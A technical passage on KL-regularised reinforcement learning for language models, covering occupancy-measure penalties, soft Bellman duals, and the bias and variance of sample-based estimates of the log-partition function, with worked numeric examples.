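One natural penalty compares the two occupancy measures as wholes. Dividing $d$ by $T$ gives a probability distribution $\mu$ over pairs of a prefix and a next token, and the penalised objective is $\sum\mu\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\mu_{\text{ref}})$. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), an algorithm from 2010, uses this idea. *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS* (Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lists table tennis and beer pong among the tasks that robots have learned with it. The original algorithm caps the KL divergence instead of penalising it, which changes only how one chooses the multiplier. Its reference distribution can come from whatever policy collected the data.

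Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, derive the dual with a tool called the Fenchel conjugate. The conjugate of a convex function $f$ is

$$f_*(u) = \max_z\ \langle z,u\rangle - f(z).$$

If $u$ lists the payoff per unit of each activity and $f(z)$ is the cost of the plan $z$, then $f_*(u)$ is the highest possible profit. When the plan is a probability distribution and its cost is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(z\|p)$, the highest profit is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{u/\beta}]$. This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula again, with payoffs in place of rewards.

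Fenchel–Rockafellar duality then says that, under mild conditions,

$$\min_z\ f(z) + g(Mz)\ =\ \max_y\ -f_*(-M^{\top}y) - g_*(y),$$

where $M$ is a matrix. Here $z$ is the occupancy $\mu$, and $f$ is the KL penalty minus the reward. The matrix $M$ computes the net flow at each prefix, and $g$ is zero if the flows balance and infinite otherwise. Each piece has a simple counterpart in the dual. The conjugate of $g$ is a linear function of the values, the transpose of $M$ turns values into the differences $V(sw) - V(s)$, and the conjugate of $f$ turns the resulting advantages into the logarithm of an average exponential. After switching signs, because we are maximising, the dual is

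$$\min_V\ \frac{V(x)}{T} + \beta\log\sum_{s,w}\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,w)\,e^{A_V(s,w)/\beta}.$$

Nachum and Dai state this dual for processes that never end, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later steps less weight, and their formula has $1-\gamma$ in place of $1/T$. Ordinary gradient descent applies because this dual has no constraints, whereas the linear programme's dual had one for every prefix and token.

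The solution $V$ gives the best occupancy through a softmax over all prefixes and tokens at once. Dividing by the total at each prefix then gives the policy:

$$\mu^*(s,w) \propto \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,w)\,e^{A_V(s,w)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(w|s) = \frac{\mu^*(s,w)}{\sum_{w'}\mu^*(s,w')}.$$

A neural network can't store a table of this size, but Nachum and Dai show that it can learn the same policy by maximum likelihood on data drawn from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, with each token weighted by $e^{A_V/\beta}$.

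All of this holds exactly only at the minimum. If we set every value in the example to zero, the dual function is 0.294, and the softmax gives a table in which a probability of 0.139 flows into the prefix a and 0.583 flows out, so it isn't the occupancy of any policy. The derivative of the dual with respect to $V(\text{a})$ is the inflow minus the outflow, −0.444, so gradient descent raises $V(\text{a})$. Dividing each entry by the total for its prefix still yields a policy, but one that picks its first token at random, because the values don't yet reflect the advantage of starting with a. One solution with balanced flows is $V(\text{start}) = 0.421$, $V(\text{a}) = 0.569$ and $V(\text{b}) = 0.211$, where the dual function is 0.211 per token. Its policy chooses a as the first token 67% of the time and then follows it with a second a 88% of the time, so it produces aa with probability 0.592.

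In practice, an optimiser stops near the minimum, where the flows are slightly out of balance. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the process, the policy is still near-optimal if the gradient is small enough. They also note that in most applications the advantage contains an average over unknown next states, which biases gradients estimated from samples. With text the next state is known, which removes this source of bias but leaves another, the logarithm of an average.

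### A penalty on the next token

The usual language-model penalty is different. By the chain rule, it is a sum of next-token divergences, weighted by how often the policy reaches each prefix:

$$\beta\sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big),\qquad d(s) = \sum_w d(s,w).$$

This expression has no separate term penalising the policy for reaching a prefix more often than the reference model does. The duality argument needs the penalty to be convex in the occupancies, which is not obvious without that term. Neu and colleagues prove that it is convex for general state spaces. Earlier work had covered only processes in which each state also records the time step.

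To find the dual, write $d(s,w) = d(s)\,\pi(w|s)$ in the Lagrangian of the linear programme and subtract the penalty:

$$V(x) + \sum_s d(s)\sum_w \pi(w|s)\Big[A_V(s,w) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(w|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|s)}\Big].$$

For a fixed prefix, the inner sum is a one-action problem whose actions are the tokens of the vocabulary. Its maximum is $\beta\log\sum_w\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|s)\,e^{A_V(s,w)/\beta}$. The factor $d(s)$ multiplies this maximum and has no penalty of its own, so the Lagrangian is unbounded if the maximum is positive at any prefix. The dual therefore minimises $V(x)$ subject to one constraint per prefix, and the smallest values that satisfy the constraints meet them with equality:

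$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_w \pi_{\text{ref}}(w|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,w)+V(sw)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. It has the form of the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth maximum in place of the hard one, and it approaches the ordinary equation as $\beta$ goes to zero. The REPS dual takes one logarithm over all prefixes and tokens together. In the soft Bellman equation, every prefix has a logarithm of its own, nested inside the logarithm of the prefix before it. The optimal policy is

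$$\pi^*(w|s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(w|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,w)+V(sw)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

We can solve the example by working backwards from the end. After b there is nothing left to gain, so $V(\text{b}) = 0$. After a, the second token earns 1 or 0:

$$V(\text{a}) = 0.5\log\big(0.5\,e^{2} + 0.5\big) \approx 0.717.$$

At the start, the two prefixes are worth 0.717 and 0:

$$V(\text{start}) = 0.5\log\big(0.5\,e^{0.717/0.5} + 0.5\big) \approx 0.477.$$

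The policy starts with a with probability 0.807 and follows it with another a with probability 0.881, so $\pi^*(\text{aa}) \approx 0.711$.

The one-action formula gives the same answer. Each of the four responses has a reference probability of 0.25, so $Z = 0.25\,e^2 + 0.75 \approx 2.597$. This gives $V^* = 0.5\log 2.597 \approx 0.477$ and $\pi^*(\text{aa}) = 0.25\,e^2/2.597 \approx 0.711$. The two methods agree because $e^{V(s)/\beta}$ is the average of $e^{(\text{remaining reward})/\beta}$ over completions of $s$ sampled from the reference model, and averaging over the second token and then the first is the same as averaging over complete responses.

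This agreement depends on the model choosing every token. Suppose a tool supplies the second token and returns a or b with equal probability. The prefix a is worth its expected reward, 0.5, and the soft Bellman equation gives $V(\text{start}) \approx 0.310$. Applying the one-action formula to complete transcripts would still give 0.477, because it reweights the tool's output as if the model could choose it. The equation in Neu and colleagues handles such cases by averaging over next states inside the exponential.

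Solving token by token does not remove the sum over responses. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe a token-by-token model as a set of conditional factors whose negative logarithms add up to one energy for the whole text. Each factor is normalised over the vocabulary only, which takes little compute. But the normaliser at $s$ contains $V(sw)$ for every possible next token $w$, and each of those values depends on all the completions that could follow.

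### How the two penalties count early tokens

The REPS policy writes aa with probability 0.592 and the soft Bellman policy with probability 0.711, although $\beta$ is 0.5 in both. The difference comes from how the joint penalty counts tokens. Write $K_t$ for the expected KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at position $t$. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the two distributions over the first $t$ tokens is $K_1 + \dots + K_t$. At $t = T$, this is the divergence between complete responses, which is the language-model penalty. The joint occupancy covers all positions, so it averages these sums:

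$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(K_1+\dots+K_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,K_t.$$

In a response of 1,000 tokens, the first token's divergence is counted 1,000 times in the sum and the last token's once. In the example, the joint penalty per response is $\beta(2K_1 + K_2)$, so a change to the first token is penalised twice as much as under the language-model penalty. The table gives the probability of each response under the different objectives.

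| Response | Reference model | No penalty | Next-token penalty | Joint occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 1 | 0.711 | 0.592 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.164 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.164 |

The three wrong responses have the same reward and the same reference probability, and the next-token penalty keeps them equally likely. Under the joint penalty, ba and bb are each twice as likely as ab, because the policy makes less of its correction at the first token and more at the second, which lowers the probability of ab. A joint penalty with equal weight on all positions therefore doesn't keep responses with equal rewards in their reference proportions, the property that made the KL penalty attractive as a tie-breaker.

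*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that the two kinds of penalty coincide for language models under other conventions. Its simpler lemma covers the case where the model answers a prompt with a single action. The occupancy of a prompt and response is then the probability of the prompt times that of the response. The prompt's probability is the same for both policies and cancels in their ratio, so the divergence between the occupancies equals the average divergence between the response distributions. This holds for every f-divergence, including the KL.

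Their lemma for token-by-token generation applies to the KL divergence and uses discounted occupancies. With positions numbered from zero, the token at position $t$ is part of the prefix that ends with it and of every longer prefix, and the discounted weights of these prefixes add up to $\gamma^t$. The joint KL divergence therefore equals $\sum_t \gamma^t K_t$, the discounted sum of next-token divergences. Early tokens count for more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the hundredth token after the first has 37% of the first token's weight. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights even out and the penalty approaches the usual undiscounted one. The lemma also requires finished responses to remain in separate states. If they share one end state, as in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, the occupancy no longer records which response led there and the equality fails.

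Outside text, many histories can lead to the same state, and the choice of penalty can matter a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to give insulin in a diabetes simulator, using a reward that put too much weight on cost. With a KL penalty on actions, the best policy scored −73,400 on the patient's health, no better than the −72,600 of the policy it started from. With a KL penalty on state-action occupancies, the best policy scored −48,900. Under the action penalty, small changes in each dose had added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range, which hardly affect a penalty that compares only actions.

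Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to diverge for language models too, once developers train the models over several turns of conversation or with tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the whole transcript, including the tools' outputs, each state still has only one history. The probabilities of the tools' outputs cancel in the log-ratio, and the two penalties remain equal. The equality no longer holds if the penalty applies to something that different transcripts can produce, such as the contents of a database.

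### A language model as a soft Q-function

The soft Bellman equation also offers a way to interpret a model that already exists. Reinforcement learning uses the name Q-function for the value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, include the reference model's log-probability in this value:

$$Q(s,w) = r(s,w) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|s) + V(sw).$$

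The soft Bellman equation then becomes $V(s) = \beta\log\sum_w e^{Q(s,w)/\beta}$, and the optimal policy is the softmax of $Q/\beta$. A language model's output layer also applies a softmax, with one logit per token. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one when the states are prefixes. We can therefore treat any language model's logits, multiplied by $\beta$, as the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

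Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy shows what the log-ratio means in this interpretation:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(w|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|s)} = r(s,w) + V(sw) - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the token. In the example, it is 0.240 for the first a and 0.283 for the second. These add up to 0.523, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.477. The first a has a positive advantage although its own reward is zero. Starting with b has an advantage of −0.477, and every later token has an advantage of zero because the reward can no longer be obtained.

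The interpretation applies to every language model, including those trained without a reward, so it is no evidence that the implied reward is sensible. Rafailov and colleagues concede that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The implied reward is also not unique, because adding a constant to all the logits at one prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters $V$ there, and with it the implied rewards. The policy in the example is optimal for a reward of 1 at the end of aa. It is also optimal if each token's reward is its advantage, which is 0.240 for the first a and 0.283 for the second, so we can't infer from its probabilities which reward the developer used.

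## Why are gradients of the dual biased or noisy?

The dual formulas contain exact averages over responses, prefixes and next states, which training software has to replace with averages over a few samples. The average of $n$ sampled rewards is an unbiased estimate of the mean reward for any $n$. In the dual, however, the averages are inside logarithms, exponentials and squares, and a nonlinear function of an unbiased estimate is usually biased.

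### The logarithm of a sample average

To estimate $V^*(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$, draw $n$ responses from the reference model and compute

$$\hat V_n = \beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\Big).$$

The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, but the logarithm is concave, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n] \le V^*$ by Jensen's inequality. With a single response, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the estimate equals the reward for any $\beta$. Zhang points out that a loss comparing each reward with this estimate then gives no training signal while the policy still equals the model that generated the response, because the difference is always zero.

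For larger $n$, write the sample average as $Z(1+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ has mean zero, and use $\log(1+\epsilon)\approx\epsilon-\epsilon^2/2$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n] \approx V^* - \frac{\beta}{2n}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z^2}.$$

In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.2$, the predicted shortfall is $1.84/n$. The table compares exact averages of the estimate with the true value. Its last column gives the average weight of C when we weight each sampled response in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. C's weight is an estimate of $\pi^*(C)$.

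| Responses sampled | Average estimate of V* | Average weight on C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.115 | 3.8% |
| 16 | 0.179 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 0.232 | 32.7% |
| Exact value | 0.249 | 42.6% |

The formula is accurate at $n = 100$, but at $n = 4$ it predicts a shortfall of 0.459, more than three times the actual value, because $\epsilon$ is far too large for the expansion to be accurate.

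The gradient has a similar bias. Take the safety constraint from the one-action dual, where $\lambda$ multiplies a safety surplus $h$, and let $w_i = e^{(r_i+\lambda h_i)/\beta}$. Differentiating the estimated dual gives a ratio of two averages:

$$\frac{\partial \hat V_n}{\partial\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The numerator and the denominator, each divided by $n$, are unbiased, but their ratio is not. Expanding it to second order, as before, gives a bias of about

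$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\Big(\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},\,h(x,y)\Big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the target policy for the current $\lambda$. In the example, $h$ is 0.2 for A and B and −0.8 for C. At $\lambda = 0$ the true gradient is −0.226: the target policy misses the safety threshold and $\lambda$ should rise. The estimate averages +0.162 with four responses and +0.075 with sixteen, so gradient descent would on average keep $\lambda$ at zero. With 100 responses the sign is right, but the gradient is 44% too small, although the estimate of $V^*$ is only 7% too low.

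In both columns, small-sample estimates lie too close to the reference model. This could explain why Huang and colleagues overestimated the safety multiplier when they had few responses per prompt. If the reference model falls short of the threshold and the estimated reweighting is too weak, reaching the threshold requires a larger multiplier. Adding prompts averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias of each prompt's estimate.

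### A few responses carry most of the weight

The estimates are also noisy, because the exponential makes the weights very unequal. Relative to their average, the weights of A, B and C are 0.29, 3.5 and 42.6. These are the ratios $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision:

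$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \;\approx\; n\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{n}{1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2]-1$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is also the variance of the ratio. In the example it is 18.4, so 100 responses have an effective sample size of about five. The same quantity determines the bias in the previous section, because $\mathrm{Var}(e^{r/\beta})/Z^2$ equals $\chi^2$.

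The loss of precision depends strongly on $\beta$. In the example, the effective sample size is 95% of the nominal sample size at $\beta = 1$, 5% at 0.2 and 1.1% at 0.1. As $\beta$ goes to zero, this fraction approaches 1%, the reference probability of the best response. If that probability were one in a million, the limit would be too.

By Jensen's inequality, $1+\chi^2$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. A target policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference model therefore needs at least 22,000 sampled responses for each effective one. Long responses make such divergences easy to reach. If the tokens were independent and each multiplied $1+\chi^2$ by only 1.01, a response of 1,000 tokens would bring it to about 21,000.

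The effective sample size computed from a batch can be misleading because it depends only on the weights of the responses that were drawn. A batch of four contains no C 96% of the time, and if all four responses are A, the weights are equal and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 4.

### Random next states

In the general duals for Markov decision processes, the advantage contains an average over next states:

$$A_V(s,w) = r(s,w) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

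The dual then applies an exponential to this average. If a program replaces the average with the value of one observed next state, it computes $\mathbb{E}[e^{V(s')/\beta}]$ instead of $e^{\mathbb{E}[V(s')]/\beta}$. The exponential is convex, so the result is too high. Collecting more transitions does not reduce the error as long as each one contributes a single next state.

Squared losses show the problem most simply. Let $\hat\delta$ be the difference between the two sides of a Bellman equation, computed with one sampled next state, and let $\delta$ be its average. Then

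$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\delta^2] = \delta^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta).$$

The variance depends on $V$, so minimising the sampled loss favours value functions that vary little between possible next states, whether or not they are correct. The gradient of $\delta^2$ is $2\,\delta\,\nabla\delta$, a product of two averages. Double sampling estimates it without bias by drawing two next states independently from the same state and action and using one in each factor. Most training data contain only one next state per action, and Nachum and Dai note that many papers ignore the resulting bias.

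This problem does not arise for plain text, because appending a token to a prefix gives only one new prefix. The average over next states therefore has a single term, and one transition gives its exact value. Zhang notes that this remains true with tools only if their output is a deterministic function of the history. A calculator would meet this condition, but a live web search or a simulated user would not.

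The problem returns with the random tool from the two-token example. With $\beta = 0.5$, the correct exponential after a first a is $e^{0.5/0.5} \approx 2.72$, but exponentiating the reward from a single tool call gives $(e^2+1)/2 \approx 4.19$ on average. This leads to the same wrong starting value as the one-action formula, 0.477 instead of 0.310. Calling the tool ten times after each a and averaging the rewards before exponentiating would lower the average exponential to 2.86.

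Bas-Serrano, Curi and colleagues (2021) show in *Logistic Q-Learning* that such errors can change which policy the method learns. In their example, the action "stay" earns a reward of 1 per step. The action "go" earns 6 but leads to a second state, where the reward is −3 per step and the probability of leaving at each step is one half. Going therefore earns nothing on average. With a weak enough KL penalty, the method based on single next states still learned to go, regardless of sample size. They call this effect "risk-seeking" because the exponential gives lucky outcomes too much weight.

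### The logistic Bellman error

Bas-Serrano and colleagues also bound this bias. Their algorithm, Q-REPS, modifies relative entropy policy search (REPS), the method with a KL penalty on joint occupancies. To run a REPS policy in a random environment, one needs to know the probabilities of the next states. Q-REPS avoids this by adding a Q-function and a second penalty on the policy, with weight $\alpha$. The policy is then a softmax of the Q-function. The dual function, which they call the logistic Bellman error, is

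$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{(s,w)\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta_Q(s,w)/\beta}\big] + (1-\gamma)\,V_Q(x), \qquad \Delta_Q(s,w) = r(s,w)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_Q(s')] - Q(s,w),$$

where $V_Q(s) = \alpha\log\sum_w\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|s)\,e^{Q(s,w)/\alpha}$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Unlike the squared Bellman error that deep Q-learning minimises, this function is convex in $Q$, and its gradient is bounded, so there is no need to clip it.

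Suppose that $\Delta_Q$ and its sampled version are never larger than $B$ in size, and that $Q$ is linear in $m$ features. With $N$ independent transitions, the sampled and true losses then differ, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most

$$\frac{8B^2}{\beta} + 56\sqrt{\frac{m\log\big((1+4BN)/\delta\big)}{N}}.$$

Collecting more data shrinks only the second term. The first comes from the random next states. For one state and action, replacing the average next value with single draws raises $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$ by about $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)/(2\beta)$, which gives the order of the first term. In the tool example, this approximation gives an error of 0.25 when the first action is $a$, and the actual error is 0.217.

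The bound offers little reassurance for language models that use tools. It requires $\beta \ge B$, where $B$ is at least 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. Language-model training commonly uses a $\beta$ of 0.2 or less. The proof also assumes that the Q-functions are bounded, which Bas-Serrano and colleagues observed in their experiments but could not prove. In tests on small control problems such as balancing a pole, Q-REPS did at least as well as the standard algorithms in the comparison.

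### Reusing draws in a squared residual

Plain text can still have a bias of the double-sampling type if the loss squares a KL divergence that the program estimates from samples. Zhang analyses a loss of this kind for training on responses from an older copy of the model, the sampler $\pi_{\text{samp}}$. The next section explains where such losses come from. For a response with reward $R$, the residual is

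$$D = R - \beta\sum_t\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(y_t|s_t)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{samp}}(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big],$$

and the loss is the average of $D^2/(2\beta)$. Computing each KL exactly requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which take a lot of storage. A cheaper option is to draw $M$ extra tokens from the sampler at each prefix and average $\log(\pi_{\text{samp}}/\pi)$ over them.

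This KL estimate is unbiased, and so is its gradient. But if the same draws appear in the residual and in its derivative, the two factors are correlated. Call the residual with estimated KLs $\hat D$. For a fixed response,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat D^2] = D^2 + \frac{\beta^2}{M}\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_{w\sim\pi_{\text{samp}}}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(w|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(w|s_t)}\Big).$$

The extra term is smallest when the policy equals the sampler, so it acts as an additional penalty for moving away from the sampler. At each prefix, the correct loss contains $\beta/2$ times the variance of the log-ratio, and reusing the draws adds $\beta/(2M)$ times the same variance. For a policy that can represent any distribution, this is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $1+1/M$. If A, B and C are single tokens and the reference model is the sampler, reusing one draw ($M=1$) changes the optimum from (0.259, 0.315,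 0.426) to (0.674, 0.235, 0.091), which is the target policy for $\beta = 0.4$.

Zhang's remedy uses at least two draws per prefix. Let $D_j$ be the residual computed with only the $j$-th draw at each prefix. Since different draws are independent, $\mathbb{E}[D_jD_l] = D^2$ for $j\ne l$, so the average of these products is an unbiased estimate of $D^2$. To compute its gradient, one multiplies the derivative from each draw by the mean residual of the other draws. The draws are single tokens and require no further generation or reward evaluation. They should be fresh at every update, because the updated policy depends on the old ones. A single KL estimate may be negative, and clipping it at zero would reintroduce bias.

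Zhang also derives a version in which the estimated KL enters the gradient only linearly, so one extra draw is enough. This draw must still be separate from the response, because if the response's own token were used instead, the two terms of the gradient would cancel and the policy would never change.

Random tool outputs do not bias the gradient of Zhang's loss, even though the loss squares a residual. They add noise to the residual, but this noise depends only on the sampler's values, which stay fixed while the policy trains. The noise therefore raises the loss by a constant, which has zero gradient. This does not hold for the squared Bellman error, because training also changes the uncertain next value.

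### From an approximate dual solution to a policy

Even with exact gradients, an optimiser stops near the minimum of the dual, where the flows in the table of occupancies do not quite balance. The policy derived from this table may not be good, because it visits prefixes in different proportions from those in the table and may often reach prefixes where the table is inaccurate. The dual function's value describes the table and bounds the optimum from above, so it does not directly measure how well the policy performs.

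The guarantee that Pacchiano and colleagues prove for REPS therefore depends on the gradient of the dual. The policy's regularised objective falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times the size of the gradient. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the reference distribution gives every state and action at least a fixed positive probability, and that every policy visits every state with at least a fixed positive probability.

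With exact gradients, accelerated gradient descent brings the dual to within order $1/T^2$ of its minimum after $T$ steps. The gradient's norm is at most of the order of the square root of this gap, $1/T$, so getting within $\epsilon$ of the best regularised objective takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best unregularised reward requires shrinking the penalty weight in proportion to $\epsilon$, which makes the dual less smooth and raises the bound to order $1/\epsilon^2$ steps.

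When the transition probabilities are unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues use a plug-in estimate. They estimate the advantages and the normalising constant from one batch of transitions, then apply the resulting weight to one fresh transition. With $N$ samples, the gap in the dual then shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the gradient like $N^{-1/4}$. The bounds are $1/\epsilon^4$ for the regularised objective and $1/\epsilon^8$ for the unregularised reward. The theorem counts samples, while their list of contributions gives the same rate in iterations. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound for the unregularised reward by 256, compared with 4 when the transitions are known. These are upper limits from one analysis, so the method may do much better in practice. Pacchiano and colleagues note that saddle-point methods take only order $1/\epsilon$ steps when the transitions are known, and leave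 open whether purely dual methods can match this.

Their assumption about visits fails for text, because a policy that always starts with b never reaches the prefix a. For text, however, there is a simpler argument. Let $\mu_V$ be the softmax table for the values $V$, let $\mu^*$ be the optimal one, and let $\delta$ be the amount by which the dual function exceeds its minimum. Substituting the formula for $\mu_V$ and using the balanced flows of $\mu^*$ gives $\delta = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^*\|\mu_V)$. Bas-Serrano and colleagues prove the corresponding identity for Q-REPS. By the chain rule, the policies' distributions over complete responses of $T$ tokens then satisfy

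$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_V) \le \frac{T\delta}{\beta}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality then bounds the difference in mean reward by $\sqrt{T\delta/(2\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,000 tokens, this bound guarantees a mean reward within 0.1 of the regularised optimum's only if $\delta$ is at most $2\times10^{-6}$. The guarantee needs no assumption about visits, but it requires solving the dual very precisely, and the biases described above are much larger than this limit on $\delta$.

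### Removing the logarithm

Adding one variable can remove the bias caused by the logarithm. In the one-action dual, $V^*$ is the minimum over $v$ of $v + \beta(\mathbb{E}[e^{(r-v)/\beta}]-1)$, which contains an average but no logarithm. The general REPS dual also has forms with and without the logarithm. As Nachum and Dai explain, the conjugate of the KL divergence is the logarithm of an average exponential if the divergence is restricted to probability distributions, and an average exponential without the logarithm otherwise. In the form without the logarithm, a single sample gives an unbiased gradient, apart from any bias due to random next states.

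However, the gradient estimates have high variance. The derivative with respect to $v$ from one response is $1-e^{(r-v)/\beta}$. At the correct $v$ in the example, it equals 0.71 for A, −2.5 for B and −41.6 for C. Over repeated draws, these values average to zero, but their standard deviation is 4.3. With a step size of 0.01, each draw of C would raise $v$ by 0.42, which is more than $V^*$. If $v$ starts at zero, drawing C first gives a derivative of −147.

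Exponentiating the whole objective also removes the logarithm. *Universal Convexification via Risk-Aversion* (2014) does this to obtain unbiased gradients of a convex objective from samples of Gaussian noise, with convergence guarantees for the exponentiated objective. When we convert such a guarantee back to the original objective, its strength depends on the size of $Z$. With $\beta = 0.2$, overestimating $Z$ by 1 changes $V^*$ by 0.05 when $Z$ is 3.5, as in the example, but by only 0.002 when $Z$ is 100. When averaged over prompts, the exponentiated objective also gives more weight to prompts with a large $Z$, so its optimum can differ from that of the original objective.

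*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) keeps the extra variable but limits the weights. It replaces the exponential $e^u$ with the softplus function $\log(1+\rho e^u)/\rho$, which grows only linearly for large $u$, so the weight of a response can never exceed $1/\rho$. In the original problem, this corresponds to a penalty that prevents the policy from giving any response more than $1/\rho$ times its reference probability. With $\rho = 0.01$, the optimal value in the example falls from 0.249 to 0.232, about the same error as the plain estimate makes with 100 responses. However, gradients for the modified problem are unbiased even with one response. The error bound depends on $\mathbb{E}[e^{2r/\beta}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]^2$, which equals $1+\chi^2$. It applies only if $\rho$ is below the reciprocal of this number, which is 0.052 in the example. A target far from the reference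 model therefore requires a small $\rho$, which allows large weights.

*Scalable Cox Regression via Grouped Risk Sets and Sharper LogSumExp Rates* (2026) proves that, for convex problems, $T$ stochastic gradient steps on the softplus form can bring the original objective to within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its optimum. The gap falls to order $\log T/T$ under stronger conditions if $\rho$ shrinks as $T$ grows. Neither result covers neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters.

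Randomising the amount of computation can remove the bias while keeping the logarithm. The true gradient equals the estimate from a small batch plus an infinite series of corrections, each from doubling the batch. Picking one correction at random and dividing it by the probability of picking it gives an estimate of their sum that is right on average. *Unbiased Simulation for Optimizing Stochastic Function Compositions* (2017) uses randomised simulation to obtain unbiased gradients for functions of an average, and proves that their variance and expected computation are finite. For a language model, the drawback would be that an occasional prompt needs a very large number of responses.

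### Saddle-point forms

Random next states need a different remedy, because the average is inside the exponential. A convex function is the maximum of a family of linear ones, and for the exponential this reads

$$e^{u} = \max_{\zeta>0}\ \zeta u - \zeta\log\zeta + \zeta.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $u$ for any fixed $\zeta$. If $u$ is an average over next states, one sampled next state therefore gives unbiased gradients for both $\zeta$ and the value function. The minimisation over values becomes a saddle-point problem, with a minimum over the values and a maximum over the weights $\zeta(s,w)$. The weights may depend on the state and action but not on the sampled next state. If they did depend on it, the maximum would be taken separately for each next state, and the average of those maxima is the biased quantity $\mathbb{E}[e^{\hat u}]$, where $\hat u$ is the value of $u$ computed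 from one next state.

Q-REPS has this limitation. Bas-Serrano and colleagues train it as a game between a learner, which updates the Q-function, and a sampler, which assigns a weight to each recorded transition. The learner's gradients are unbiased for the sampled loss, but that loss keeps the bias described above because each weight depends on the recorded next state. They suggest drawing an independent next state from a simulator for the learner's gradient. This breaks the correlation between the two factors, but a weight computed from the recorded next state is still too high on average. Removing that error would require fresh next states for the sampler's updates too.

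Saddle-point problems are also harder to optimise. Nachum and Dai warn that the linear form can lead to instability or poor convergence. Li and colleagues illustrated the same risk for safety multipliers, where the updates can circle the solution. Bas-Serrano and colleagues found that setting the weights to their best values at every step was sometimes too aggressive, and that small updates were more stable.

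Applying the same approach to a prompt's log-partition function leads back to the original problem. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the maximum of $J(\pi)$ over distributions $\pi$, so the auxiliary variable is a policy over responses. Avoiding the bias this way means training that policy on $J$. The gradient of $J$ is a plain average over the policy's responses.

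## How do training methods get around the log-partition function?

Training the policy on $J$ avoids $\log Z(x)$, but each update needs responses from the current policy. Many methods instead fit the formula for the target policy, which works with responses from other sources too. Taking logarithms of that formula gives one equation per response:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x).$$

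The last term is $V^*(x)$. It is the same number for every response to a prompt, but computing it requires the rewards of all of them. Log-ratio regression puts an intercept $c(x)$ in its place and minimises the squared error:

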